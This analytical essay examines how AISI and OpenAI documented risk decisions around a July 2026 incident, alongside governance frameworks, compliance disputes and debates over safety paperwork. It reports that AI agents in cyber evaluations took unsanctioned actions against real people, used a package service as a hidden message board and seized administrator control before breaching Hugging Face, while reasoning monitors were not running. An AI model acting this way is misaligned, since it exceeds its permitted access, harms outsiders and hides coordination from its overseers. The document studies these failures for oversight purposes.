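AISI was relying on an outdated risk acceptance in July 2026, when agents in its cyber tests targeted real people. It had given the agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI writes that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier generations of models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced.

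AISI's public summary doesn't identify who made the judgement, give its date, or mention any condition for reopening it. The arrival of a more capable model would have been a useful condition. AISI gave all seven models in the July tests internet access, including Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions.

The same staff, with the same expectations, might still have renewed the permission at a review in June. AISI hadn't anticipated that agents would use the internet to act against real people, and it writes that instructions forbidding this hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. But a review would have given staff a chance to notice that nobody was monitoring the transcripts live.

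AISI already used finer network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber tests. It is now building them into those too, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

### OpenAI's decisions before the break-in

OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. By then, OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times.

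In late May, an internal team saw cases of disallowed internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents using Artifactory, the software package service, as a message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

After agents overloaded the service on 4 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, removed a shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the service. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which was a good early sign. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

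The published accounts of these decisions, and of AISI's, leave most of an acceptance record blank.

| Decision | Authority | Reasons given | Conditions for stopping or reviewing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI allows open internet access | Not stated | Realistic testing; agents need to download tools | None stated |
| OpenAI lets the evaluation continue on 27 June | On-call staff advised; nobody named as deciding | None stated | None stated |
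| OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July | Not stated | Fixes to the package service were in place | None stated |

If the restart on 7 July had depended on no agent reaching an outside address, that condition would have failed within about a day. It could have mattered only if somebody had noticed the failure. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors for stated reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

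Information travelled in a way that resembles Challenger. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Yet OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. They rebuilt the service without understanding what agents had been using it for, and the rebuild happened to wipe the board. The comparison is limited because OpenAI hasn't said whether the earlier observations were in a written record that the leaders could have consulted.

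The blanks in the table show only that information wasn't published, and the practices may still exist. OpenAI may hold a ticket from 7 July with a name, a reason and a list of conditions. Its August report concentrated on technical lessons, and the company said it was still reviewing its processes. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues couldn't provide the missing information because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's response.

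### A reason that appeared only in email

The reason for one decision about testing became public through news reporting, not an official report. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees told the reporters that no extra security measures followed.

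The reporters saw the emails, but the employees are anonymous and the article doesn't print the whole exchange. Taken at face value, the emails record a hazard, a decision by people with authority, and a reason. They don't include a condition, an expiry date or an estimate of the remaining risk. An investigator who searched only a risk register would probably miss them.

In its August account, OpenAI concedes that the monitors didn't cover these evaluations, which supports part of the warning. But the company also writes that it had invested heavily in such monitoring before the incident, and that the monitoring covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The employees' concern and OpenAI's description could both be accurate, because they may refer to different parts of the company.

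Employees also told Frenkel and colleagues that company president Greg Brockman and security chief Dane Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave the chief executive or a designee the final say on whether safeguards were sufficient. The framework and the employees' accounts may concern different decisions. A well-documented release decision doesn't help much if the damage comes from an internal test that someone else approved months earlier.

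### OpenAI's new rules on who decides

In its August report, OpenAI plans to define who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. The new rule instead requires a reason to let a run continue after such an alert, and that reason can be logged.

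In September, OpenAI added a procedure for reporting misaligned behaviour. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that researchers report cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Organisations should also record decisions not to investigate, because these produce the least paperwork and may look very different a month later.

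OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists recorded dissents and a check for missing residual risks among the other guidelines. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

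Giving several reviewers a veto could make each of them less careful, because each can assume that another will catch the problem. The guidelines partly address this by holding the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. The review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open who decides when the group isn't consulted.

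There is some evidence that OpenAI's tests now affect its decisions. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and of staying within a task's scope. Altman called this the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. One cancelled release doesn't show that the new documents caused the decision, but it makes the process more credible.

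The rules have also been changing. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting that framework at the time. A record of the decision would need to identify the framework version in force, or later readers may judge the decision by rules that didn't exist yet.

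### Two disputes over whether a company followed its own rules

In 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them afterwards.

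The test began before anyone had given the approval that the process required. The later approval can't show that anyone weighed the risk before users saw the model. A reader could tell that the approval came late from a log that gave both dates, but not from one that listed only "approved: yes".

OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagree about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI released the model without them. It argued that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

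OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only if high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests hadn't shown such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

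OpenAI's reading of the framework may be the intended one, but outsiders couldn't confirm this from the text. The company published its interpretation alongside the model, so readers couldn't tell whether it had settled on that meaning before or after learning which safeguards were ready. A note recording the interpretation, dated before the tests, would have shown this. The framework also depended on a property that nobody could measure directly, which is the same weakness as a risk acceptance condition with no corresponding log field.

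### Counting records across many organisations

Individual cases can't show how common these gaps are, but New York City's law on hiring algorithms has produced some broader figures. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to have the tools independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

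The 95% of employers for which no audit was found did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. If 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance. If 300 did, compliance would be 6%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply.

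The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The sample is small and the violations are only potential, but the difference suggests that the result depends heavily on how closely reviewers read the records.

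The 2025 AI Agent Index examined what developers had published about 30 prominent AI agent products. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The index relies on public information, so a developer that tests carefully and publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test. It also leaves out the thousands of agents that companies build for themselves, such as the shop's refund agent.

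To measure missing practice, researchers need to see internal records, as Rempel, Mäder and colleagues did in their study of seven safety-critical software projects. Researchers could do an equivalent study of agents by picking 100 logged actions at random from each of several companies and asking for the risk acceptance behind each action. They would have to count cases where no acceptance was found separately from cases where the company declined to show it.

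### Can more paperwork make work less safe?

The safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan, with colleagues, have argued that responding to missing or unread records by requiring more of them can backfire. In a 2018 paper they described "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer.

They identify three ways clutter builds up. With duplication, several documents do the same job, as when the shop's risk team, its insurer and the agent's vendor each have a form for the same hazard. Generalisation applies a rule beyond the cases that need it, for example by requiring a full risk acceptance for an agent that only drafts product descriptions. Over-specification prescribes more detail than the hazard requires. Removing clutter is hard because nobody wants to be blamed for deleting a safety form if an accident follows.

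Clutter can do harm by taking people's time and attention away from looking for hazards. It can also teach them that safety means filling in forms. This argument is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning and workplace examples than on measured accident rates. The Nimrod case supports part of it, because four years of paperwork gave false reassurance. But the inquiry also concluded that a competent version of the same document would have saved the aircraft, so the case doesn't support getting rid of the document.

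The evidence is better for a simpler document, the surgical safety checklist. Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in different countries, and the share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. David Urbach and colleagues then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists. The share of patients who died there fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so other changes may have affected them. A common explanation for the difference is that the first hospitals trained their teams to use the checklist, while some staff in Ontario may have only ticked the boxes. A checklist prompts people during an operation, so these results are only a rough guide to what a risk acceptance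 would do.

The experiments by Mäder and Egyed also support documentation, because developers with trace links worked faster and made fewer mistakes. But the links helped those developers with a task they were doing, whereas a signatory who gets a 40-page risk acceptance for a low-risk agent may have no task that the document helps with.

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his view that the company, sprinting between launches, is failing to reach the level of care he thinks is needed. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson criticises the company's pace and culture and doesn't blame the reports, but if he is right, regular safety reports didn't ensure enough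 care.

A company can find clutter by asking which decision each document could change and who reads it before that decision. The shop might find that nobody reads its insurer's form and drop it. It should be more careful about dropping risk acceptances just because they have never led to a refusal. If the shop considers 20 acceptances a year and one in 50 deserves refusal, there is about a 67% chance that none deserves refusal in a given year. The shop could get a quicker answer by submitting a seeded case, such as an acceptance for a fictional agent whose evidence plainly contradicts its risk estimate, and seeing whether anyone refuses to sign.
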